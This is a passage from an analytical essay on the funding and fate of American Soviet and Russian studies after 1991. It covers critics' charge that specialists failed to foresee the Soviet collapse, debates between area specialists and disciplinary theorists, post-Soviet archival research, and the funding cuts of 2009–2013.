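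| Schools answering that census | over 400 (1989–90) | 106 (2008) |
| Degrees in Russian language and literature | 715 (1971) | 340 (2011) |
| Title VI grants to centres, all regions, in 2013 dollars | $49 million (1969) | $31 million (1991–93 average), before the cut of 2011 |
| Title VI centres for Russia and Eastern Europe | 15 (1988–91) | 15 (1997–2000) |
| Title VIII | $10 million (best year to 2008) | never under $3.6 million to 2008 |
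| Aid to the former Soviet Union | $2.16 billion (1994) | $230 million (1992); $625 million (1997) after the peak |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | $461 million (2000) | $188 million (1992) |
| Ford Foundation, Russian programmes | $10.6 million a year on average (2000–09) | operations in Russia ended in 2009 |
| MacArthur Foundation, in and on Russia | $8.5–9 million a year on average (1991–2011) | about half that from 2011 |

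## Whether missing the Soviet collapse cost the field its support

Most American grants for Soviet studies continued after 1991, but critics now had an argument for ending them. They said specialists had not earned their money because they had failed to foresee the most important event in their subject. "Never has so much money been allocated to study one country," Richard Pipes wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1995, yet at the end "the experts found themselves utterly unprepared". *The CIA Vindicated*, by Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson, published that year in *The National Interest*, opens by quoting Pipes but argues that the CIA, at least, had seen the collapse coming.

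If the field's patrons agreed with Pipes, some of its later losses were punishment for bad work and had little to do with the end of the Soviet threat.

### The accusation

The historian Martin Malia made the most ambitious version of the charge in his book *The Soviet Tragedy*, which The New York Review of Books reviewed at length in September 1994. Malia blamed social scientists for applying ideas from the study of Western countries, such as modernisation and interest groups, until the Soviet Union looked like "just another society". He thought it was nothing of the kind, because the Communist Party ruled in the name of an ideology and could not survive if it accepted private property or rival parties. He argued that modern nations do not fall apart after a few years of reform, so the collapse proved that specialists had misunderstood what they were studying, which is a more serious complaint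 than that they got a date wrong.

Pipes was more interested in motives. *Where Sovietologists Went Wrong*, an excerpt from his memoirs, argues that fear of nuclear war made American specialists conciliatory, and that they played up similarities between the two sides. Pipes writes that they were "lavishly funded" by government and foundations, and that they kept people with very different views out of their conferences and joint projects. Scholars could disagree about how stable the Soviet regime was, he writes, but could not call it unstable.

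*The National Interest* devoted its spring 1993 issue to the subject. Malia, Pipes and Robert Conquest, the historian of Stalin's purges, all wrote for it. Conquest criticized Jerry Hough, who had revised Merle Fainsod's standard textbook after Fainsod's death and changed its title from *How Russia Is Ruled* to *How the Soviet Union Is Governed*. Conquest pointed out that Fainsod's index had sixty references to forced labour camps and Hough's had none.

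The contributors disagreed, though, about why the Soviet Union fell. According to the publisher's summary of *The Strange Death of Soviet Communism*, the book made from the issue, Francis Fukuyama wrote about long-term social change, Vladimir Kontorovich about economic stagnation, and Myron Rush about the "accidental and precedent-breaking" way in which Gorbachev came to power. If Rush was right, it is hard to see how anyone in 1980 could have predicted the collapse.

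The critics complained that specialists had thought the Soviet Union was stable, overestimated its economy, and neglected its non-Russian peoples. They tended not to separate these three complaints, though the evidence for each is quite different.

### Stability

The complaint about stability is largely correct. Alexander Dallin, a Stanford historian and one of the field's senior figures, conceded in an interview, *Looking Back at Sovietology* (Abele 1990), that the system had proved "much more fragile than I or most of us imagined". Soviet secrecy and false statistics were partly to blame, but Dallin did not accept them as an excuse.

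Specialists had at least thought of collapse. Engerman told ChinaTalk that writers in the 1980s usually listed a very wide range of possible futures, from a return to Stalinism to the complete dissolution of political society. They then settled on a narrow range in the middle, where the country muddled through, well or badly. These conclusions, he said, "were right until they weren't". It is difficult to say how wrong such a forecast was unless the forecaster gave probabilities, because someone who gave collapse a one in ten chance in 1985 could have written the same final chapter as someone who gave it no chance.

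A few people went further. The Dutch essay *Voorspellen* describes a conference held early in Gorbachev's rule, where most speakers doubted that he could reform the system. One of them, Richard Burks, thought there was a good chance of a major crisis followed by a change of regime. Seweryn Bialer and Robert Byrnes had also written of a Soviet "crisis" in the early 1980s, although Dallin complained that they never defined the word.

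Hough misjudged how long the Soviet system would last. In 1988 he wrote that it was "wildly optimistic" to think the system would shatter within five to ten years, and in 1990 he expected Gorbachev to stay in power until at least 1995. An earlier essay in The New York Review of Books collected these forecasts and many others like them. But Dallin also credits Hough as one of the few who anticipated Gorbachev's rise and a strong turn to reform. Hough's belief that the system could change helped him foresee this, but apparently also kept him from seeing that the reforms were failing.

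The critics' own record was mixed. Malia was among the first to argue, in early 1990, that reformed communism would fail. But he told the *Review* that he had given up on the Soviet Union after 1963, partly because it seemed hopeless, with "no foreseeable possibility of its collapsing". Many conservatives had regarded the Party as more or less immovable, and Gorbachev surprised them at least as much as he surprised Hough.

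Pipes's explanation, that a wish to get on with Moscow caused the error, does not account for why most specialists without that wish made it too. His claim about exclusion is also hard to reconcile with his own career, which he spent as a professor at Harvard apart from two years in the Reagan White House.

### The economy

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former academic, did the most to spread the complaint about the economy. He wrote in 1990 that for forty years Americans had "hugely overestimated" the size and growth of the Soviet economy, and in 1991 he said they had overestimated its size roughly threefold. Newspapers repeated this as fact. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, compared such claims with what economists had written at the time and found that most of the claims were wrong.

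Moynihan's description fits the late 1950s. CIA director Allen Dulles warned Congress that Soviet industry might grow by 8 or 9 percent a year for another decade, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. But in January 1964 the CIA reported that annual Soviet growth, which had run at 6 to 10 percent during the 1950s, had fallen below 2.5 percent in both 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of that, and growth partly recovered, but the long-term decline continued. In 1966 Abram Bergson of Harvard, the leading academic in the subject, called the slowdown a "very familiar fact". Igor Birman, an émigré economist and critic of the field, said people began to talk about Soviet economic problems at a date about fifteen years after that.

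By the end of the 1960s, economists also had a good explanation for slowing Soviet growth. The Soviet Union had grown by adding workers and machines, and Bergson saw that this could not continue indefinitely. If a country invests a constant share of its income, its capital stock and its income eventually grow at the same rate, g. Suppose its workforce grows at a rate n. If capital accounts for a share a of growth and labour for the rest, and productivity does not improve, then g = a × g + (1 − a) × n. This holds only when g equals n, so an economy growing faster than its workforce must slow towards the workforce's rate. The demographer Murray Feshbach told Congress in 1970 to expect the Soviet working-age population to grow by about 1 percent a year until 1990.

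The leadership could invest a larger share of income only by holding down consumption, which it could not do indefinitely. The alternative was to raise productivity, but productivity growth was disappearing. A 1967 CIA study estimated that growth at 2.8 percent a year in the late 1950s and 0.6 percent in the early 1960s. By 1977 the agency had concluded that productivity fell in the early 1970s. Many economists blamed central planning itself. Gregory Grossman of Berkeley argued in 1962 that an economy without markets could not handle the complexity of modern industry, and other scholars used the word "crisis" in 1966.

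The CIA's estimates of the size of the Soviet economy were too high, though by much less than Moynihan thought. The CIA put Soviet output at about 58 percent of American output in 1975. Angus Maddison, an authority on historical national accounts, later put it at about 45 percent, which would make the CIA's figure a little under 30 percent too high. If the CIA had been off by a factor of three, the true figure would have been about 19 percent. Trachtenberg doubts that an economy that small could have supported the Soviet armed forces. He also warns that any such ratio depends on many assumptions, some of them rather arbitrary.

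Government analysts described the same decline just before Gorbachev's reforms. A 1985 intelligence estimate, quoted in The National Interest, put average growth at 5.3 percent a year in the late 1960s, 3.7 percent in the early 1970s, 2.6 percent in the late 1970s and 1.6 percent in Brezhnev's last years.

None of this showed that the state would fall. A country can stagnate for a long time, and the Defense Intelligence Agency insisted almost to the end that the slowdown would not affect Soviet military spending. Economists had also become bad at explaining their work. Engerman told ChinaTalk that it required so much specialised knowledge that they "lost the ability to talk to anyone who didn't have it". Chris Miller, the economic historian who interviewed him, recalled that in his famous textbook Paul Samuelson kept moving the date at which the Soviet economy would overtake the American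 one, a prediction that specialists had dropped by about the 1970s. It seems more likely that the rest of the field was not reading the economists than that the economists had misled it, as Malia claimed they had.

### The nationalities

The easiest complaint to prove is that the field neglected the non-Russian peoples. Michael Karpovich of Harvard, who trained many of the first generation of historians, supervised eight dissertations on the Soviet nationalities. Only one, by Pipes, was published. Engerman, who gave this example to Inside Higher Ed, says scholars worried a great deal about the gap but did very little to fill it. Small programmes at Berkeley and the University of Washington were more open to the subject, but they were well outside the mainstream.

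Scholars neglected the Soviet Union's non-Russian peoples partly for practical reasons. The languages were hard to learn, and the Soviet authorities kept foreigners out of most of the country. But many scholars also believed that only Moscow mattered, and that people would care less about nationality as their society modernised. Soviet officials believed much the same, as did social scientists who did not study the Soviet Union. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* calls ethnicity the most striking case of a general failure by sociologists and political scientists to anticipate events.

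Hough wrote in 1987 that the Soviet Union's many nationalities would help hold it together, because they would make Russian intellectuals more cautious about demanding elections. In 1990 he saw no evidence that the republics could demand more than limited sovereignty, but within about a year they were independent states.

More research might not have produced the right forecast. The French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse did study the Soviet nationalities, and she saw early that the union was unstable. But she expected the danger to come from high birth rates in Central Asia, and it did not. Engerman thinks nationality explains how the Soviet Union broke up, but that the pressure on it was ultimately economic. Scholars who knew more about Ukraine and the Baltic republics might still not have predicted the collapse, but they would have been much less surprised by the form it took.

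### Whether anyone could have known

Timur Kuran, then at the University of Southern California, argued in 1991 that major revolutions will always come as a surprise. People under a repressive government hide what they think, because opposing it alone is much more dangerous than opposing it in a crowd. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they join. Nobody can observe these thresholds, and people may not know their own.

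In a hypothetical town, all eight people privately hate the government. Each has a threshold, the number of protesters they must see before joining, and the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, but everyone else needs to see at least two protesters, so nobody joins and the town looks loyal.

Now suppose that one of the people with a threshold of 2 has a bad week at work and drops to 1. This person joins the lone protester, and two protesters are enough to bring out the other person with a threshold of 2. That makes three, and so on until all eight are in the street, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed and only one person has become slightly more willing to protest.

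Suppose instead that the most timid person drops from 7 to 2. Nothing happens, because there is still only one protester and everyone else needs at least two. Yet an analyst who somehow measured the town's average courage would have been more alarmed by this change than by the much smaller one that mattered.

Some evidence suggests that the participants were surprised too. Four months after communism fell in East Germany, a polling institute asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5 percent said they had, 18 percent said they had but not so quickly, and 76 percent said it had been a complete surprise.

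The essayist in *The New York Review of Books* complained that such a theory can predict "anything and its opposite or nothing at all". That is a little unfair, because Kuran's argument implies that public obedience is poor evidence of support. Specialists who took this seriously in 1985 would have been less confident that the Soviet Union would muddle through.

The argument excuses the forecasts of 1985 better than those of 1990, because by 1990 Gorbachev had made protest safer for everybody by relaxing censorship and weakening the Party. In the example, this is like lowering all the thresholds together. He did it in public, and some analysts noticed. Berkowitz and Richelson report that the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis was more worried about Gorbachev's future than anyone else in the intelligence agencies, and said so.

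Dallin's defence of the field was more modest. He observed that American scholars had failed to predict the civil rights movement or the reaction to the Vietnam War in their own country, where information was far easier to get, and that Khrushchev had not foreseen his own removal. He did not think that predicting particular events was a fair test. But he accepted that what happens should at least fall within the range that an analyst considers possible. By that standard the forecasters of the 1980s narrowly pass, since dissolution was on their lists. (Dallin gave this answer before the collapse, when the question was why Gorbachev's reforms had surprised everyone. The interview appeared in a series that the government paid for through Title VIII.)

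William Odom, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, disagreed with Dallin about almost everything, but he also said that prediction was the wrong test. He wanted to judge scholars by how well they understood the logic of the system. The early postwar scholars had described the Soviet Union as totalitarian, with an official ideology, a single party, police terror, a planned economy, and state monopolies of weapons and communications. When terror declined after Stalin, many younger scholars dropped the description. Odom thought they should have asked what the other features would produce without the terror. His own answer, given in hindsight, was corruption, local cliques and a slow loss of central control, which is a fair description of the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

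Stephen Cohen, one of the best known of these younger "revisionists", had blamed the older school, charging that early Sovietology was too uniform and studied the leaders at the expense of everyone else. Dallin thought Cohen exaggerated the uniformity, but agreed that the field had neglected society and knew "frightfully little" about what people outside the elite believed. Odom in turn named Cohen among those who had overstated how pluralist the system was becoming.

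The political scientist Michael Cox was less forgiving than Dallin. He asked why obvious signs of Soviet weakness had done so little to change the general view that the country was a strong superpower. Soviet influence abroad was mostly confined to very poor countries, and the economy was a heavy burden on the state. Other empires in this position had given up their territories, yet few specialists concluded that the Soviet Union might have to do the same. I find this the most damaging version of the complaint, because specialists could see these weaknesses without guessing at anyone's hidden opinions.

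### Whether funders punished the field

There is little evidence that any patron cut its support because specialists had missed the collapse. Engerman says that the controversy over this failure troubled Washington and the universities for about five years after 1991, but none of the critics or defenders quoted here names a grant that a foundation refused or an appropriation that Congress reduced because of it. A foundation's internal correspondence might contain such evidence, since officers who lose faith in a field seldom announce it.

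The timing does not suggest punishment either. Moynihan was already making his case in 1990 and 1991, yet in 1991 Congress made Title VIII permanent and passed the act that created the Boren Fellowships, which Foreign Exchanges' *The Decline and Fall of Area Studies* lists among the federal awards for language and area training. Title VI spending on centres then rose for several years. Inflation was reducing the real value of Title VIII funding, but it had been doing so since 1985.

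Politicians who were angry about the failure mostly blamed the CIA. Moynihan wanted to abolish the agency and divide its work between the State and Defense Departments. He said that academic economists had shared the mistake, but his proposal did not target university centres. According to Berkowitz and Richelson, the supposed failure also helped justify a commission on the future of the intelligence agencies and a reorganisation at the CIA.

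The field's losses also did not match its errors. Economists had the best record of any group in the field, yet their subject was the most at risk of dying out, and had been since before the collapse. Some of the scholars the critics most disliked did well. Conquest suggested that a 1985 book by the historian J. Arch Getty, which played down Stalin's terror, was "perhaps the most ludicrous book on the Soviet period ever published". By 1994 Yale University Press had chosen Getty to help edit a volume of newly released Soviet documents on the purges.

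The clearest link between the field's failure and its funding comes from a newspaper column written two decades after the Soviet collapse. After Title VIII lost its money in 2013, The Moscow Times' *Defunding Russian Studies May Be a Blessing* (2013) argued that the field had already destroyed itself, and that it might not be bad to lose a generation of experts and "start with a clean slate". But the column gave this as a reason to welcome the cut, and said the State Department had made it "to save a few dollars".

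Missing the collapse could still have hurt the field inside universities. A political science department deciding whether to replace a retiring Soviet specialist did not have to explain its decision, and colleagues who already doubted the value of area studies could now cite a famous failure.

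## How university disciplines absorbed the study of Russia

American area-studies centres can pay for language classes, seminars, travel and graduate fellowships, but they rarely appoint professors. Departments do that, and they are organised by discipline. When a political science department loses its Russia specialist, it can hire another, or a specialist on Brazil, or someone who studies elections statistically without focusing on any one country. Atkinson's 1990 survey had already found that universities often did not replace a specialist on the region with another. In political science, a long-standing dispute over what counts as good research made replacement even less likely.

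### Area specialists and theorists

Robert Bates, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on Africa, described the two sides of the quarrel in *Area Studies and the Discipline* (1997), and admitted that he was caricaturing both. The area specialist learns a region's languages, history and literature, does fieldwork there, and writes for anyone who studies the same place. The "social scientist" looks for regularities that hold everywhere, treats South African election results exactly like American ones, and writes for other political scientists. Graduate students do not have time to become both. Bates gave the example of a student choosing between courses in African history and econometrics, and by 1997 many were choosing econometrics.

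In his account, this gave department chairs more power. Political scientists who studied foreign countries had long belonged to area centres with their own money for seminars, travel and fellowships, so they had little reason to defer to their chair. As that money shrank, chairs could judge them by the standards of the discipline. Scholars in mid-career suffered most, because they had trained as area specialists and now compared badly with younger colleagues. Departments that would once have promoted them often declined to, hoping to fill the post later with someone from the new generation.

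Outside money had therefore helped area specialists more than the amounts suggest. It gave them some independence from the people who decided on their promotion, though it did not usually pay their salaries.

Bates thought the causes lay outside the universities, in federal deficits and the end of the Cold War, and he said foundations had made things worse by moving in the same direction as the government. This partly supports the common account, but Title VI grants to centres were rising in the early 1990s, and some academics' hostility towards area studies was much older than these pressures. An *Editor's Foreword* responding to Bates in a scholarly journal recalled that Richard Lambert, the author of a national review of the field a quarter of a century earlier, had been "a bit puzzled by the force of negative feelings" that some other academics had towards area studies. Stanley Katz,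 a former president of the American Council of Learned Societies, wrote that he had entered the field just as "a great edifice was beginning to crumble", when area studies was about thirty years old, which would have been some years before the Soviet Union fell.

Bates had been blunter in 1996, in a newsletter for specialists in comparative politics, the branch of political science that compares countries. Harbeson (1997) quotes him as reporting a consensus among academics "that area studies has failed to generate scientific knowledge". In the same letter, Bates called declining investment in area studies a "loss to the social sciences". He wanted the knowledge that area specialists had, but with political scientists judging its value.

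Chalmers Johnson, who studied East Asian politics, was one of the best-known defenders of area studies. Years earlier, in *Political Science and East Asian Area Studies*, he had mocked the "guardian of the methodological flame" who turned up every year with another complaint, and had called the study of American government "the biggest area study of them all". In 1994 he and E. B. Keehn called rational choice theory a disaster in the making for Asian studies in an article in *The National Interest*. The theory explains political events as the combined result of individuals each choosing what best serves their own ends. Johnson's contribution to the 1997 symposium in which Bates's article appeared was titled *Preconception vs. Observation*, which sums up the usual objection to the theorists.

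Bates accepted the point about American politics. He wrote that specialists on the United States had come to see that their own hard-won findings were "area-bound". A scholar who studies only one country cannot tell what difference it makes to have a president instead of a prime minister, so the theorists needed people who knew other countries.

He illustrated the bargain with the Plateau Tonga of Zambia, whom the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson had studied. They lived together peacefully and shared their belongings, yet they were privately terrified of their neighbours' envy and anger. Colson argued that this fear kept the peace. In the simplest mathematical version, a villager could gain g by seizing a neighbour's land, but believes that the neighbour will retaliate with probability p, causing a loss of c. The villager behaves well as long as p × c is greater than g. Since everyone behaves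 well, nobody finds out whether p is really that high, and the fear can last for generations. This version gives researchers new predictions to check, such as that people should behave worse where a thief can easily move away, because retaliation is less likely there.

The theory also fails without local knowledge. If a mayor sends the police after a political rival, he may be breaking a truce, or he may be punishing the rival for breaking it. Punishment can be a step towards reconciliation, so the two cases may lead to opposite outcomes. Only someone who knows the history of the quarrel can tell which he is doing.

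This proposal was reasonable but demanding. Students would need languages as well as statistics and formal theory, so they would take longer to finish, at a time when administrators wanted shorter degrees. Promotion committees would have to give young scholars credit for skills they were still learning. A department could avoid these difficulties by hiring a good theorist instead. Bates ended by saying that area specialists must be ready to tell a dean what their area had contributed to "the broader discipline", and that they would increasingly have to, but he did not suggest that theorists might have to tell a dean what the discipline had contributed to the understanding of Africa.

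Pepinsky (2025), in *Comparative Politics Needs Area Studies, and Area Studies Needs Comparative Politics*, dates the most heated period of these debates to roughly 1990–2010. They were much less heated outside American political science, and *Contextualizing the Contextualizers*, the introduction to a forum on the subject, reports that in some places they were almost absent. This suggests that the debates owed a good deal to how the discipline worked in the United States.

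It certainly discouraged specialists on Russia. In March 2014, the month Russia annexed Crimea, Angela Stent of Georgetown complained in the *Washington Post* that "number-crunching and abstract models" had taken over political science. Only a "very brave or dedicated" doctoral student who wanted an academic job would now become a Russia expert, she wrote in a passage quoted by Park. Stent was on the losing side of the argument, but Bates, who was on the winning side, had said much the same about the incentives in 1997.

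### The end of the regional committees

The Social Science Research Council helped create Soviet studies in the 1940s. By the early 1990s it and the American Council of Learned Societies ran eleven regional committees, which planned research and gave out fellowships. In March 1996 the two councils announced they would close all eleven. New research networks would work on themes that crossed regions, and panels of regional experts would only advise.

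The end of the Cold War had more to do with this than with the quarrel in political science. Heginbotham (1994), in *Rethinking International Scholarship*, argued that private foundations and the government had funded area studies mostly to understand the adversary, and then the countries the two sides were competing for. This was an unusual admission from the Council's vice-president. He added that funders had been generous to scholars whose work had nothing to do with the Cold War, and even to some hostile to its aims. Defence officials had protected these scholars too. According to the historian David Ludden's *Area Studies in the Age of Globalization*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger rescued international and area studies when President Reagan tried to abolish the Department of Education.

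After 1991, Heginbotham wrote, funders lost interest in particular countries and wanted to know how to build markets, parliaments, courts and independent newspapers. In February 1994 the Mellon Foundation told university presidents about a new programme of seminars on themes such as nationalism and religious rivalry, which was "largely intended to replace" its support for traditional area studies. The loss of the Soviet adversary therefore changed what foundations paid for in the study of Africa and Latin America as well as Russia.

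Iris Berger, who represented historians on the Council's board, reported to the American Historical Association (1997) that the board had discussed the change for several years "under pressure from major funders whose priorities were shifting". By September 1995 it was a foregone conclusion that the emphasis on area studies would end. Under the old system, regional specialists from several disciplines had judged applications to study their region. The new fellowships for dissertation research weighed discipline, area and theme together, and gave priority to applicants who could draw broader conclusions from a local case. Berger expected historians with a narrow geographical focus to do worse. Historians still submitted 27 percent of the 889 proposals for the new fellowships, just behind anthropologists.

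The new system was less of a break with area studies than it appeared. It still paid graduate students to do research abroad, and in the late 1990s the Ford Foundation started a six-year, $25 million programme to revive area studies. Soviet studies also had some protection that the study of most other regions lacked. Several of the old Soviet committee's research and training programmes continued under a new committee tied to Title VIII, so they did not depend on the foundations changing their minds.

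Engerman gives academics much of the blame for the decline of area studies, and also blames the Council, which he thinks had done as much as any organisation to define and defend the field. He accepts that regional boundaries are not ideal for studying migration, trade or religion, but he told Inside Higher Ed that scholars had ended up promoting research on such subjects "without promoting a deep understanding of the countries and cultures involved". His judgement is a little harsh on the Council, which had to keep its funders, but it is fairer to the departments, since nobody has shown that a foundation told them whom to hire.

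Heginbotham had expected the need for local knowledge to grow. He pointed to the experts on markets and elections who had rushed into post-communist countries and done poorly, largely because they knew too little about those countries. He may have been right, but a country can need more people who understand Russia even when no particular university department has a reason to hire one. Matlock had given a similar warning about government agencies in 1983.

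### What historians found in the archives

The study of Russia fared better in history departments. Historians usually hire by place and period, and they admire colleagues who can read documents that nobody else has seen. Before 1991, Western scholars had so few Soviet archival documents that Merle Fainsod could write a famous book from the captured files of one provincial city. Then the archives of the Soviet Union and its allies began to open.

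The Cold War International History Project, which began at the Wilson Center in 1991 with help from the MacArthur Foundation, organised much of the early work. Mark Kramer recalls in *A Tribute to the Woodrow Wilson Center* (2025) that its first director, James Hershberg, recruited him in early 1992 after hearing that he knew all the languages of the former Warsaw Pact. The project gave younger scholars grants and practical help to work in archives across the former Soviet bloc. They gave the project photocopies of what they found, and it published many of the documents in its *Bulletin*, with translations and commentary. One issue ran to 1,200 pages. English readers could then check historians' claims about Soviet decisions against the sources, which had rarely been possible before.

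Hope Harrison's research on the Berlin Wall shows how this worked. In 1992 she was a graduate student studying the origins of the decision to build the wall. She was one of the first Western historians to use the formerly top-secret party and government archives in both Moscow and Berlin, and Hershberg asked her to keep a diary of her work there, which he published that autumn. The project then reached an agreement with the central party archive in Moscow that let Harrison and others see important documents and present their findings at a conference in the city in January 1993. Four months later she published a 55-page working paper with her own translations of nine high-level documents, including letters between Nikita Khrushchev and the East German leader Walter Ulbricht.

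Harrison's documents showed Ulbricht pushing Khrushchev to close the border in Berlin, which Khrushchev had long resisted. Heginbotham says that Cold War funders had encouraged scholars to concentrate on Moscow because they saw the satellite countries as dominated by it and therefore peripheral. Yet Ulbricht, the leader of a satellite, had helped to drive Soviet policy in one of the most dangerous disputes of the period. Harrison could not have established that from Western archives, and Soviet archives alone would have given her only half of the correspondence.

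Harrison's career also shows how a new source of evidence could lead to a job in a discipline. In 1994 the American society for historians of foreign relations invited her to speak at the opening session of its annual conference, where an editor from Princeton University Press offered to publish her book. The book came out in 2003, after ten years of return trips to Moscow and Berlin. Hershberg became a professor of history at George Washington University.

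Kramer and Harrison wrote these recollections in 2025 for a tribute to the Wilson Center after it had lost its federal funding, so they had good reason to be generous. The Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti, who contributed to the same tribute, recalls that many older European scholars at first dismissed the new findings as irrelevant. But his mentor put some of the findings into a university textbook in 1994, and Italian students used its later editions for decades. The dates and publications are also easy to check, and they show a research programme growing while enrolment in Russian classes was falling.

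### Russia as one case among many

After 1991 social scientists could put their questions to Russians in Russia, whereas in 1950 Harvard had to interview refugees in Germany to find out what Soviet citizens thought. Timothy Frye, editor of the journal *Post-Soviet Affairs*, emphasized this change in *Russian Studies Is Thriving Not Dying*, published in The National Interest. He listed recent work on protest and social media, and on whether President Putin's approval ratings were real.

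Frye and three colleagues had used a method called a list experiment to study Putin's approval ratings. The researcher asks a randomly chosen half of the sample how many politicians on a list of three they support, without asking which ones. The other half gets the same list plus Putin. If the first group averages 1.2 and the second 1.9, about 70 percent of people support Putin, yet hardly anyone has had to reveal their opinion of him. In early 2015 the method estimated his support at about 80 percent, within ten points of what Russians said when asked directly.

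This is a partial answer to Timur Kuran's argument that people under repressive governments hide what they think. It measures private opinion better than an ordinary poll does, though it would not reveal how many other protesters a person would need to see before joining them. It is also the sort of number-crunching Stent complained about, and specialists learned something about Russia from it that they could not have learned from fluent Russian and a good knowledge of its history.

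Frye claimed that the study of Russia had become more mainstream in political science than at any time since the 1950s and early 1960s. He noted that scholars trained after the Soviet collapse, and scholars from Russia itself, were doing much of the work. As an editor, he saw the papers that succeeded, and he had an interest in the field's reputation. The leading journals could also be full of articles on Russia while few universities were hiring people to write them, because journals choose among papers by scholars who already have jobs or hope to get one.

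The collapse had also produced something close to an experiment, because more than two dozen countries left communism at about the same time and ended up with very different governments and economies. *Post-Postcommunism*, a review essay in the journal *World Politics*, describes countries that consolidated democracy easily and several whose transitions were incomplete. This range lets scholars ask why countries with similar starting points diverged. Stephen Hanson, the former president of ASEEES, said that the lean years had turned specialists like him into "early specialists in globalization".

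The study of nationalism, once one of the field's worst failures, became one of its strengths. According to PONARS Eurasia, an oral history of Columbia's Harriman Institute found that networks of experts on Russia and Eurasia had helped pioneer the subject. The institute sponsored the project, but the claim is plausible, since scholars who had just watched fifteen states emerge from one had an obvious reason to study nationalism.

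Changes in Russia also shaped what scholars of its culture and history looked for. In *What Comes after "Post-Soviet" in Russian Studies?* (2009), the literary scholar Julie Buckler compared the field's upheaval to the economic "shock therapy" that Western advisers prescribed for Russia. She wrote that right after 1991, Western specialists turned to the last decades of the tsars and to early Russian capitalism, and found that Russia had been "much more like us than we had imagined". That reading was convenient in the 1990s but became less convincing as Russia grew more authoritarian.

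In *Plus ça change*, Regina Smyth (2023) argued that the field had shown over these three decades that it could identify gaps, recognise dead ends and adjust. Her article appeared in an issue of *Post-Soviet Affairs* about how to study the region after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She also argued that the 1990s had shown that a dramatic change of methods does not mean starting again from nothing, and she wanted scholars to add approaches instead of replacing the ones they had. Although Smyth was defending a field, her advice is close to the combination Bates had proposed in 1997 when he told one to justify itself.

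### New names

The field changed its names at very different speeds. The Glasgow journal *Soviet Studies* became *Europe-Asia Studies* in 1993, just over a year after the Soviet Union dissolved. On December 17 of that year, Congress renamed the Title VIII act in a law that updated or repealed dozens of Cold War statutes. The new title replaced "Soviet" with a reference to the independent states that had succeeded the Soviet Union, according to legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Congress updated the act's findings in the same way but still justified studying these countries on national security grounds.

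The scholars took much longer to rename their association. The American Association for the Advancement of Slavic Studies (AAASS) became the Association for Slavic, East European, and Eurasian Studies only in 2010, after years of discussion. The old name had never suited it, because members also studied Hungarians, Georgians and Kazakhs, who are not Slavs, and after 1991 several of these peoples had states of their own.

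Part of the difficulty was that nobody was sure what the field's names should now describe. About ten years after the Soviet collapse, Julian Cooper of Birmingham observed that some formerly communist countries had joined NATO and that even the former Soviet republics were getting harder to treat as a distinct area. He wrote that the discipline, "if it still exists", had no agreed name.

Bonnell and Breslauer (1998) argued in *Soviet and Post-Soviet Area Studies* that the institutions for studying the region had changed little since the Soviet collapse, apart from some new names. The Title VI competitions, for example, were still funding fifteen centres for Russia and Eastern Europe. But the questions scholars asked and the disciplines they came from had changed.

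The study of Russia seems to have survived in history departments. A historian of Russia in 2005 needed the same languages as one in 1985, could read far more material, and still worked in a department that was likely to think of the post as a Russian one. In political science, the field came closer to being replaced. Political scientists learned a great deal about Russia after 1991, some of it with better methods than the Sovietologists had, but they held their jobs as specialists in elections, protest or authoritarian rule. When one of them leaves, the department does not have to hire another Russia specialist.

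The new arrangement had one advantage in that the salary of a professor in a political science department did not depend on anyone in Washington fearing Russia. The older arrangement did depend on that fear, but some of its patrons wanted a certain number of Russia specialists and would pay to train them, while departments had no such target.

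## Funding cuts as tension with Russia returned, 2009–2021

Graduate fellowships, language courses and research trips depended on outside funders even where professors' salaries did not. Between 2009 and 2013, most of the large funders cut back. The Ford Foundation ended its operations in Russia, the MacArthur Foundation halved its grants, Title VI lost nearly half its budget, and the State Department stopped funding Title VIII. About six months after the State Department's decision, Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine.

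This order of events damages the common account less than it seems to, because the Obama administration had begun a "reset" of relations with Moscow in 2009, which gave a patron who paid for the field out of fear some reason to stop. A better test is what patrons did after March 2014, when Russia had plainly become a rival again.

### The foundations and Title VI

Ford left in 2009. Over the previous decade, its average annual spending on Russian programmes had exceeded the most Title VIII ever received in a year. Yalowitz and Rojansky wrote in The National Interest that MacArthur halved its grants from 2011 and ended its support for higher education. The Carnegie Corporation kept its spending steady. Judging by their earlier averages, Ford and MacArthur together withdrew around $15 million a year, more than four times what Title VIII cost in 2012, though an unknown share had gone to people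 in Russia.

Yalowitz and Rojansky think the Russian government "clearly contributed" to the decline by attacking foreign "interference" and cracking down on Russian organisations that took foreign money. This probably mattered to foundations whose grantees lived in Russia and could get into trouble for accepting their money. But Russia's best-known measure, the law that made many foreign-funded groups register as "foreign agents", dates from 2012, three years after Ford left and a year after MacArthur began cutting. Moscow also could not have stopped a foundation that found Russia too difficult from moving its money to Russian studies at American universities, but on the whole Ford and MacArthur do not seem to have done so.

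The reduction in Title VI had even less to do with Russia. By 2014 the programme had lost nearly half of its 2010 funding, leaving less than $70 million for centres covering every region of the world. African, Asian and Latin American studies were cut too, so the reduction cannot have been a judgement on how dangerous Russia was. Congress was trying to reduce overall federal spending, and area studies had few defenders. The budget of the Open World exchanges also fell, from $14 million to $8 million.

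### How Title VIII reached zero

The common account should fit Title VIII best, because the programme covered only Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union and Congress had justified it on national security grounds. In December 2009, the U.S. Congress ordered in its fiscal 2010 spending law that "not less than $5,000,000 shall be made available" for the programme from the Economic Support Fund, a foreign aid account. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Operations Appropriations* (2011) reports that Congress carried the 2010 provisions over into fiscal 2011. By 2012 the programme had about $3.5 million, according to Leighton's *Title VIII* (2013), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Other sources put the figure at $3.3 million.

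Alexander Gabuev wrote in The Guardian that "all of the problems" stemmed from "a poorly chosen verb" in the budget for fiscal 2013. By his account, Congress changed "shall" to "may" in May 2012, so the State Department no longer had to pay for research on the region.

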